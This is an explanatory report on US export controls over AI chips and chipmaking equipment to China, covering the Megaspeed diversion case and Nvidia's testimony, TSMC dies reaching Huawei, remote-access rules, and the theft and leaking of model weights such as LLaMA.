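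*Recursive Self-Denial*, by the China-focused research firm Rhodium Group, estimates that ending smuggling, restricting rented computing and withdrawing the H200 licences would together widen the American lead over China in 2027 from six times to twelve. It does not separate the effect of ending smuggling from that of the other two measures. By 2030 the lead would depend mainly on whether Chinese factories can expand production. Rhodium expects it to reach seventeen times if they struggle and to fall to five times if they succeed.

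## Cut-down chips, rented servers and the Megaspeed case

By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese companies got more than half of their AI computing power by buying foreign chips legally or renting them abroad, which was also generally legal. Nvidia helped with the purchases by designing chips that fell just under the American limits.

### How Nvidia designed chips to fit the limits

BIS's main measure of a chip is total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 does 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. A chip can usually do about twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so its TPP stays roughly the same whichever length the maker quotes.

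In October 2022, BIS restricted a chip only if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and links to other chips that ran at 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) or more. BIS included link speed because developers split the training of a large model among thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. Within weeks Nvidia was selling the A800, which calculated just as fast but had links of 400 GB/s. In 2023 it made the H800 from the H100 in the same way. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

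*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) removed the test for links a year after BIS introduced it, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. The rule also began to limit performance density, a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a TPP of 2,368, under the 2,400 at which licensing began for a chip of its density.

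The H20 had 15% of the H100's TPP, which made it poor for training. But its memory was faster, and BIS had not limited memory speed. Memory speed often determines how fast a chip can run a finished model, so the H20 was good for answering users' questions. In December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around the limits, she would control it the very next day. BIS did not restrict the H20 until April 2025, and that July the government agreed to let sales resume under license.

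| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | When Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 | Until August 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 | November 2022 to October 2023 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 3,350 | 2023, until October |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | 2024 to April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 900 | 4,800 | Never |

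### Licensed sales of the H200

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped trying to keep all chips like the H100 out of China. It moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s to case-by-case review if they were exported from the United States to China or Macau. The H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory, is well within both limits, while the B200 is not. Chinese buyers could now apply for the H200, which has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20, a chip Nvidia had needed a licence to sell to China nine months earlier.

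The new policy still applied a presumption of denial to buyers outside China whose headquarters or parent company was in China (Federal Register, 2026). A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Malaysia. BIS may have preferred sales that started in the United States, where a laboratory had to test the chips before export.

Few H200s have followed. Grunewald's estimate of 40,000 is about 6% of Epoch AI's median for smuggled computing power to the end of 2025.

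### Why Chinese companies could rent what they could not buy

BIS decided in January 2009, and repeated in 2014, that a company does not export anything by letting a foreigner use its computers. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, explains that an export meant hardware or software left for another country, and a customer who logged in from Beijing received neither. The same customer could train a model on chips in Malaysia and download the weights when training finished.

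ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, used this route on a large scale. The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance was working with the provider Aolani Cloud to install about 500 Nvidia systems worth more than $2.5 billion. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, the 36,000 chips would equal about 90,000 H100s, more than twice the computing power of all the H200s that Grunewald thinks had reached China.

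Nvidia presented such rentals as a way to keep American technology in the lead, according to Thairath Online, a Thai news site. The argument has some force, because a provider can cut off a customer, and inspectors can visit a rented server in Johor more easily than one in Shenzhen. But weights that the customer has already downloaded to China stay there after access ends, so the power to cut off access is most useful before a training run finishes.

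Buying the hardware abroad was harder, because the licence requirement for companies headquartered in China applied there too. Some exporters wondered whether BIS had suspended that requirement in May 2025, when it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS told them in June 2026 that it had not, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*.

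Any company in the United States, including a foreign-owned one, can buy chips there without an export licence. CBS News found that some American companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026)). Whether such a deal is lawful depends on who the final customer is and, if the chips leave the country, on who controls the company that receives them. Ownership is also one of the main questions about Megaspeed.

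### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023, rents out Nvidia chips in data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. Its customers include the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Bloomberg calculated from customs records that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, about 136,000 chips. More than half were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200.

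Bloomberg reported that only about 86,000 of the chips had been found, which left about 50,000 missing. Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips when they visited Megaspeed's sites, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*.

The gap does not prove that the chips went to China. Chips can sit in boxes for months while builders finish a data centre, and Megaspeed still had a large one under construction in Kota Tinggi, Malaysia, in October 2026. The gap Bloomberg reported and Nvidia's later claim to have found nearly all the chips could both be accurate, because chips missing in 2025 may have been installed by the time of Nvidia's claim. But a count made a year later cannot show where the chips were in between.

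Electricity records would be better evidence. The missing chips would need about 80 megawatts, going by Epoch AI's rating of them and Grunewald's power figure for the Super Micro servers. Megaspeed or its landlords should have bills that show when a load of that size began.

### Who owned Megaspeed

If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was a Chinese company, its suppliers needed licences for every advanced chip it bought from November 2023 onwards, even if the chips never left Malaysia. If its owner was Singaporean, the same purchases were legal as long as the chips stayed out of China.

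On paper, the man behind Megaspeed is Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean. In October 2025 reporters from The Straits Times went to the address of Monster Investment, a company he owns, and found a co-working space whose receptionist had no record of the company (Cheong and Lim (2025), in *The Megaspeed Mystery*). They could not find Tan either. BIS now gives "7Road International" as an alias of Megaspeed's Singapore and Thai companies (Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026)). 7Road is a Chinese games company, and press reports have described Megaspeed as its spin-off. Neither the alias nor the reported spin-off establishes who controlled Megaspeed when it bought the chips.

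### The investigations, and Megaspeed's reply

The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. Singapore's police and customs service began their own in February 2025, over suspected false declarations in the purchase of servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia. In May 2025 American investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. American and Singaporean officials also inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive (*U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026)).

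Singapore's police concluded in February 2026 that they had too little evidence that she had committed an offence. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company, and the authorities warned her and barred her from returning (Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026)).

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce and Justice departments confirmed that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation. A week later BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, with a presumption that it would refuse any licence. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions of Singapore, is an Alibaba subsidiary, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were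 or would become involved in diversion. It did not find that diversion had taken place, and did not need to, because a listing requires much less evidence than a conviction.

Megaspeed denies the allegations. It says it did "lawful business" and that Alice Huang left in August 2025 (The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026)). It says it has cooperated with the American authorities and hired a US law firm to make a full inventory of its chips. That inventory could help its case, although the company is paying for it.

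### How Jensen Huang changed his account

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned on 12 November 2026 after acknowledging a relationship with Alice Huang, to whom he is not related. Nvidia reinstated him later that month after President Trump intervened. US officials suspect Alice Huang of ties to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. The relationship matters to export controls because Nvidia's compliance staff had to assess a customer whose executive was close to their own chief executive. That was a weakness in the company's checks even if Jensen Huang never interfered with them.

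Two House committees questioned Jensen Huang in private on 1 December. His opening statement included "Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee in writing, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China". Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, points out that the first statement was about what Megaspeed did, while the second was only about what Huang believed. Prosecutors could prove that Megaspeed diverted chips without contradicting the second statement.

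He also dropped his assurance that Nvidia had complied with all export laws, and said no company could stop smuggling alone. According to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, he accepted under questioning that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. This was about Nvidia's chips in general and was not an admission about Megaspeed, but it was a clear retreat from his earlier position that there was no evidence of diversion.

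The committee's Republican majority reported that Huang could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made or why it had stopped selling. His answers did little to reassure the majority, because Megaspeed had imported billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's products. Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, accused him of "willful blindness" (CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026)).

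Some of the rewording may reflect a lawyer's caution during a criminal investigation, and a chief executive would not normally vet customers himself. Mast said that the account given by Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, did not match Huang's, and that he believed Teter more.

### Who had to know, and the missing letter

Mast's phrase has a legal meaning. Under BIS's regulations, an exporter "knows" that goods are going to a forbidden user if it is aware of a high probability of this, and officials can infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids the facts. So it would not be enough for Nvidia to show that Huang believed Megaspeed was honest. Prosecutors could ask what Nvidia's sales and compliance staff had seen, such as the size of the new company's orders and the small number of Blackwell chips at its sites.

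The government can end such arguments in advance with an "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells an exporter that it needs a licence for a particular product or customer, so the exporter cannot later plead ignorance. BIS had already used such letters to stop Nvidia from selling the A100 and H100 to China in August 2022 and the H20 in April 2025. Nvidia says it never received one about Megaspeed and that its block was voluntary (Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*).

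The Commerce Department has not explained why. Investigators may not have wanted to alert Megaspeed, although asking Nvidia for its records and interviewing Megaspeed's chief executive would have done that anyway. Officials may have thought a letter pointless once Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Or the department may have been reluctant to act. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not blacklisting the company sooner. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, has asked Lutnick for a list of every such letter since January 2025.

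Nvidia's block was also narrower than an official one, because it did not bind the distributors and server makers who resell its chips. Crypto News Navigator reports that another batch of Blackwell chips reached Megaspeed, apparently in November 2025, five months after the block. The chips may have come from an earlier order or another seller. BIS could have stopped every seller at once by putting Megaspeed on the Entity List, which it did seventeen months after Nvidia's block.

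This makes both sides' accounts less convincing. The government suspected Megaspeed in 2024 and left Megaspeed's suppliers to decide for themselves. Nvidia could have asked who owned a customer of this size without a letter.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS issued new restrictions a few days after Huang resigned, and they took effect on 19 November (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, had never seen that before (Stan, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026).

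One part requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. An official will now review most sales like those that brokers in the smuggling cases declared as going to Malaysia or Singapore.

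The exemption does not cover American subsidiaries of Chinese parent companies, which would need a licence under the older requirement. But a California company owned by private individuals from China may have no parent company, so the exemption might still cover it. CBS News found Chinese-owned American companies passing chips to Southeast Asia.

The other part of the rule covers renting. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre abroad if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. In H100s, this is

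12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 760 chips,

or about 95 servers with eight chips each. About 300 B200s would reach the same limit. ByteDance's 36,000 chips in Malaysia would exceed it about 120 times over.

BIS controls the chips rather than the rental, but the restriction continues after the sale. A data centre that bought its chips for other customers needs a licence if it later starts renting that much power to a Chinese company. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide applications case by case.

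A limit of 760 H100s will not stop a Chinese company from training a capable model. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 57 days and about 2.8 million chip-hours on its H800s. On 760 chips with the same TPP, the same work would take about five months. This estimate ignores memory limits, which might make a cluster that small impractical for a model of V3's size. The limit would matter much more for the largest models, since a training run ten times as big would take more than four years.

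BIS also tried to stop operators from dividing one large cluster into small ones. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to the combined total of linked data centres if they share resources and balance work between them. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts of computing power at unconnected sites. This would be of little use for a single training run but good enough for running finished models, which requires much less communication between chips.

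### Objections to the rule

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, and analysts there expect the rule to slow growth (CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026)). Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, warns that it could end the region's boom. Malaysia's government has told data centres to comply. Singapore is still studying the details, and its government says it does not condone companies that use their links with Singapore to break other countries' laws (Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Both governments have reason to cooperate, since BIS has threatened import restrictions and tighter controls on countries that tolerate evasion. But they may also respond to that threat by looking for suppliers outside American control.

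Lawyers dispute how BIS described earlier rentals to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls some of its statements "contestable", and the Wiley note concludes that US controls did not bar such rentals before November. If BIS now punishes data centres for services that its own opinions of 2009 and 2014 allowed, it can expect lawsuits. The Export Control Reform Act allowed BIS to issue the rule without first asking for comments (Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Companies can comment until 19 January 2027.

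The exemption for commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or products to show a user, may be the hardest part to enforce. BIS does not consider these systems a comparable security threat, but they run on the same chips as language models, and ByteDance depends on them. To know which kind of model a customer is training, a company renting out servers would have to inspect the customer's work or trust its word, as server makers trusted the smugglers' end-user statements.

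The rule also seems to leave out Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States, because it applies to chips exported or transferred abroad. American officials can at least inspect the data centres there and subpoena their records.

The rule's timing raised doubts about its motive. The Commerce Department issued it on the day President Trump left for Asia, where he was to meet President Xi Jinping, and Reuters described the department as scrambling to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling (The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026)). An administration that writes a rule quickly can also withdraw it quickly, as BIS did with the AI Diffusion Rule.

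### Chip bills in Congress

An act of Congress would be harder to reverse. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block licences for advanced chips bound for China, much as it already can with major arms sales. It would therefore affect H200 sales more than rentals. Jim Banks, a Republican senator, got it into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in July 2026 (WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026)). In January, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power to control rented computing.

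Neither measure is certain to be in the final defence bill. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had got only as far as the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Hanson reported on 3 December that some of the export-control proposals could still become part of a year-end defence package.

Opponents want Congress to leave chips out of the defence bill. Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argues in his column *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that the provisions would harm the American chip industry. The Megaspeed affair has made that harder to argue. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Scott, a Republican, said that rented chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, like smuggling, "cannot be tolerated" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the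 Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Huang put profits ahead of national security.

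## Huawei's chips and the machines that make them

Huawei, a Chinese telecoms and electronics company, designs the Ascend processors, China's main alternative to Nvidia's AI chips. Since 2020 the United States has barred companies from supplying Huawei with chips made using American technology, and almost every advanced chip factory uses some. The ban therefore covers Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, yet TSMC made the main component of many Ascend chips.

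### The Sophgo order

TSMC makes chips to its customers' designs, and in 2023 and 2024 one of those customers was Sophgo, a Chinese design company that was not yet on the Entity List. Sophgo ordered dies, the bare pieces of silicon that do a chip's calculations. A die becomes a usable AI chip only after it is packaged with memory.

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die inside. The die matched the one that Sophgo had ordered, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, which denied any business with Huawei. The House Select Committee on China (2026) alleges that Sophgo is a Huawei front company. In January 2025 BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List.

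Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million dies of this design and that they had probably gone to Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* says government officials told CSIS that the number was more than two million. The committee values the order at about $500 million.

Huawei's later chip, the 910C, joins two such dies and has about three-quarters of the H100's TPP. Two to three million dies would provide 750,000 to 1.1 million H100-equivalents if every die ended up in a working 910C. That is more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all the computing power smuggled into China through the end of 2025. Some dies fail during packaging, so the true figure is lower. By comparison, $500 million would have bought only 10,000 H100s at the smuggler's price of $50,000 each, although Huawei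 also had to pay for memory and packaging.

TSMC had some reason to be suspicious. Sophgo's chip closely resembled the original Ascend 910, which TSMC had made for Huawei before the ban, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. Heim argued that TSMC should not have made an AI design like this for any company headquartered in China. But BIS acknowledges that contracts may forbid a chipmaker from analysing a customer's design file, and that a chip's performance is hard to judge from the file anyway.

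TSMC says that it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020 and that it is cooperating with investigators. The law allows a fine of twice the value of the illegal sales, which would be about $1 billion. In August 2026, nearly two years after the teardown, the committee still described that penalty as "potential".

### Checking the chip instead of trusting the customer

Before the Sophgo case, BIS told chipmakers to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. BIS acknowledged in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that this warning sign was inadequate. Some chips with fewer transistors exceeded the performance limits, and a customer could order a modest die and have another company package it into a more powerful product.

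Since 31 January 2025 chipmakers have had to presume that any processor or other logic chip made with a 16-nanometre or more advanced process is a restricted AI chip for data centres. (The number is a label for a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers are more advanced.) A chipmaker knows which process it is using, whatever the customer claims about the design. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) lists the ways to rebut the presumption:

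- An approved or authorised designer attests that the chip is below the performance limit.
- The chipmaker packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and verifies the number of transistors.
- An approved packaging company verifies the number.

BIS initially approved 33 chip designers, including Nvidia and Apple, and 24 packagers. It excluded companies headquartered in China from both lists because they might come under pressure to give chipmakers false information. A Chinese designer could still get 7-nanometre chips from TSMC if an independent count of the transistors was low enough.

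BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. This made it unclear whether the duty on chipmakers still applied, because the worldwide licence requirement behind that duty had first appeared in the rule. In August 2026 the House committee asked BIS to settle the question, though the committee believed that TSMC and the others were still complying. Two senators had already asked for tighter rules on making AI chips for the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026).

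In November 2026 BIS removed the transistor-count option for unapproved designers that are in China or have a Chinese parent. TSMC then halted affected orders at 16 nanometres and below from customers without a licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Chinese designers can generally still order 28- and 40-nanometre chips without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. One source told Reuters that some Chinese designers of AI chips had been using TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the rule took effect, but Reuters could not verify how they had done so.

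The presumption also covers many harmless products. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*, points out that the 16- and 14-nanometre processes are about a decade old and that the new rule threatens chips for phones, televisions and cars. The designers of these chips now have a reason to move their orders to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, which would gain revenue and experience.

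TSMC is also looking more closely at customers' shareholders, packagers and shipping routes, including for orders from Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China. These checks are needed because a false customer can register in a country that the rule does not cover.

### Buying machines before the ban

To make advanced chips at home, China needs machines that only a few companies sell. Lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, are the hardest to replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China.

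Chinese factories could buy older lithography machines, and they hurried to do so before new limits began. China accounted for 8% of ASML's machine sales in the first quarter of 2023 and 46% in the third, according to the company's results. The Netherlands began requiring licences for more of these machines in September 2023. Some of the rise came from ASML filling old orders while other customers delayed theirs. In October 2025 the House committee reported that Chinese buyers had spent $38 billion with the five leading equipment makers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. Most of those purchases were lawful, partly because American, Dutch and Japanese controls did not cover the same machines and buyers.

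Another way round the controls is to buy through a company that is not on the Entity List. In 2023 Bloomberg reported that the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip industry's trade group, had warned that Huawei was building factories under other companies' names. If so, a supplier could have sold American machines to these factories without seeing Huawei's name on the order.

### Applied Materials and the size of penalties

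In the best-documented breach, the American equipment maker Applied Materials sent 56 shipments of equipment, worth about $126 million, through its Korean subsidiary to SMIC, which had been on the Entity List since late 2020 (Gerut 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). Assembling a machine in a third country does not by itself free its American modules from US controls, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026).

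In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million, the legal maximum, for export violations involving SMIC, and to carry out two internal audits (Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026)). Suppliers to Huawei had paid much less in proportion to their sales. Seagate, the hard drive maker, settled in 2023. Bosch, the German engineering company, agreed to pay $36 million for $72 million in "illicit" sales (Morales, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in 'illicit' sales* (2026)).

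| Company | Buyer | Value of sales | Penalty | Penalty as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | Huawei | More than $1.1 billion | $300 million | About 27% |
| Bosch | Huawei | $72 million | $36 million | 50% |
| Applied Materials | SMIC | About $126 million | $252 million | 200% |

Unlike the broker in the earlier calculation, these companies delivered the goods and kept the payment. If a supplier's profit is a share m of the sale value V, and the penalty is F, breaking the rule loses money on average only if the chance of getting caught is above mV / F. With a profit of half the sale price and a penalty of twice the price, that threshold is 25%. With a penalty of half the price, the supplier would break even only if it were certain to get caught. This leaves out legal costs and damage to reputation, and some companies break the rules by mistake. But comparing only profits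 and penalties, the Applied Materials penalty was the only one large enough to deter a supplier with a good chance of escaping notice.

### The affiliates rule

On 30 September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company that is at least 50% owned by listed companies. The rule adds their stakes together, so it covers a factory in which one listed company has 30% and another has 25%. Suppliers would have to find out who owns their customers instead of checking names against a list.

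The rule would make it harder for SMIC or Huawei to buy through a new subsidiary. It would do less to stop a listed buyer from using a company it controls through contracts, loans or friendly shareholders. It also might not cover a separate company that places an order on Huawei's behalf, as Sophgo allegedly did.

BIS suspended the rule after about six weeks. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the latest extension of the suspension to the truce between Washington and Beijing. Unless BIS acts again, the rule will take effect again after 10 January 2027. Until then, an unlisted subsidiary can buy what its listed parent cannot, unless another control covers the product or the factory.

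### How many chips Huawei can make

Huawei has relied on its stock of TSMC dies while SMIC expanded. SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that the stock would supply Huawei through 2024 and 2025 and run out within nine months, by which time SMIC would have enough capacity to replace it. The 904,000 H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counted as made in China therefore probably include many chips with Taiwanese dies.

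SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips without EUV machines by printing the finest patterns in several passes. Each extra pass costs time and can add defects, which matter most for large chips. In the simplest model, the share of chips that work, called the yield, is

Y = e^(−AD),

where A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D is the number of serious defects per square centimetre. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 55% of AI dies of 6 square centimetres would work. With 0.2, only 30% would. For a phone chip of one square centimetre, the same change lowers the yield only from 90% to 82%. Real yields can be higher because designers can switch off a faulty part of a chip and sell the rest.

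Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026 and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies of all kinds, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. If Huawei met its 910C target, those chips alone would provide about 450,000 H100-equivalents.

Low yields probably do not explain why the target was no higher. A standard wafer, the silicon disc that a factory cuts into chips, has room for about 90 dies of 6 square centimetres. At a yield of 30%, 27 of them work, so 1.6 million dies would take about 59,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month, enough to meet the year's target in about six weeks. SMIC also has to make phone chips, and the capacity estimate may be too high, but it would have to be far too high for the supply of dies to be the main limit.

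Memory is a more likely bottleneck. In October 2025 TechInsights found older high-bandwidth memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix in the 910C, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Both companies say they stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 controls. BIS did not restrict this memory for China as a whole until December 2024, so other Chinese buyers had years to stockpile it. Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* predicts that memory will be the bottleneck in making the chip.

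Packaging may be less of a problem. In 2016 AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, gave the Chinese company Tongfu a permanent licence to use AMD's packaging technology for any customer. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, concludes that current US controls cannot restrict this licence.

### China's own lithography machines

China is further behind in lithography. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing a Chinese-made version of the older type of machine it now buys from ASML. That December, Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers. It could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

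The prototype's builders used parts from older ASML machines bought second-hand, according to Reuters. Nobody is known to have smuggled a complete EUV machine into China, but smaller parts are easier to hide, and engineers can take their knowledge across a border without shipping anything.

### Why machines are harder to smuggle than chips

An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes and ships in about 40 containers, and ASML's engineers spend months installing it. An AI server is easier to hide, and a smuggler could sell it to anyone with a data centre, whereas only a few factories could use an EUV machine.

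| Feature | Dies from a contract chipmaker | Advanced chipmaking machines |
|---|---|---|
| Free to copy? | Designs yes, dies no | No |
| Sellers | TSMC, Samsung and very few others | One for EUV, a handful for most other types |
| Units needed | Millions, but one customer can order them | Hundreds for a large factory |
| Support after sale | None | Constant repairs, spare parts and adjustment |
| Who could notice | Chipmaker, packagers, teardown laboratories | Manufacturer's installers and service engineers |

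These advantages depend on the manufacturer's cooperation. Applied Materials sold its machines itself, so they did not have to be hidden from the manufacturer. The engineers who installed Toshiba Machine's milling machines in Leningrad also knew where the machines were.

Withdrawing service also does not necessarily stop a factory. In October 2022 BIS barred Americans from supporting advanced chip factories in China without a licence, and American equipment makers pulled their engineers out of YMTC, a Chinese memory maker, within days, but YMTC kept producing. A factory with trained staff and spare parts can keep its machines running for years, though perhaps with lower yields, and can repair one machine with parts from another. Cutting off service therefore does the most damage soon after installation, before local engineers have learned to maintain the machines themselves.

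## Stolen, leaked and imitated AI models

A company that cannot get enough chips to train a leading AI model may try to get a finished one instead. Someone may leak the model's weights to the company, or a thief may copy them. The company may also train its own model on the other model's answers, a method called distillation.

Weights are harder to contain than chips. A chip smuggler has to move many servers, but a thief has to steal a model's weights only once because, like the design file for a gun, they can then be copied for free. SecurityWeek pointed out in 2024 that the owner may not notice the theft.

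Weights are easier to protect in other respects, because they are secret and the developer can keep them in a few guarded data centres. But according to *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, developers sometimes also keep weights on researchers' own computers, though this is becoming less common.

Whoever takes the weights also needs hardware to run them. A model with a trillion parameters (the learned numbers), stored at one byte each, needs about a terabyte of memory. One server with eight H200s has slightly more than that. A single smuggled server could run the model for a small group, but a service for millions of people would need thousands of chips. The need for hardware stops most hobbyists, but it does not stop governments, even those with modest budgets.

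### How long it takes to copy a model

The same trillion-parameter model is a file of 8 × 10¹² bits. Over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (10⁹ bits) a second, sending it takes

8 × 10¹² / 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds,

or about 2.2 hours. At 10 megabits a second it takes 800,000 seconds, about nine days.

A developer can therefore gain time by limiting how fast data may leave the computers that hold the weights. If security staff had a 20% chance each day of noticing an unusual transfer, they would catch about 87% of thefts that took nine days but only about 2% of those that took 2.2 hours. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced such limits in May 2025.

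Such limits are practical because a model's normal output is tiny. A 500-word answer is about 3 kilobytes of text, so a terabyte equals more than 300 million answers. But developers also have legitimate reasons to move whole models, for example to a new data centre, and each exception to the limits is a possible route for theft. An attacker can also shorten the transfer by compressing the file, with some loss of quality. An insider with access to the machines may not need the network, since a terabyte fits on a drive the size of a matchbox.

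### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 and 65 billion parameters. It gave the weights to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later somebody posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link led to a file-sharing network where everyone who downloads a file also uploads pieces of it to others. The largest model took up about 130 gigabytes, which takes about 17 minutes to download over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection.

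Meta asked websites to remove copies of its leaked LLaMA models, but this had little effect, as with the State Department's order to take down the Liberator gun files. Within weeks of the leak, volunteers had written software that ran the smaller models on a laptop.

Meta's screening had a basic weakness, because Meta had to trust everyone it approved. If 1,000 people have a file and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. A model from the French developer Mistral also appeared online in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

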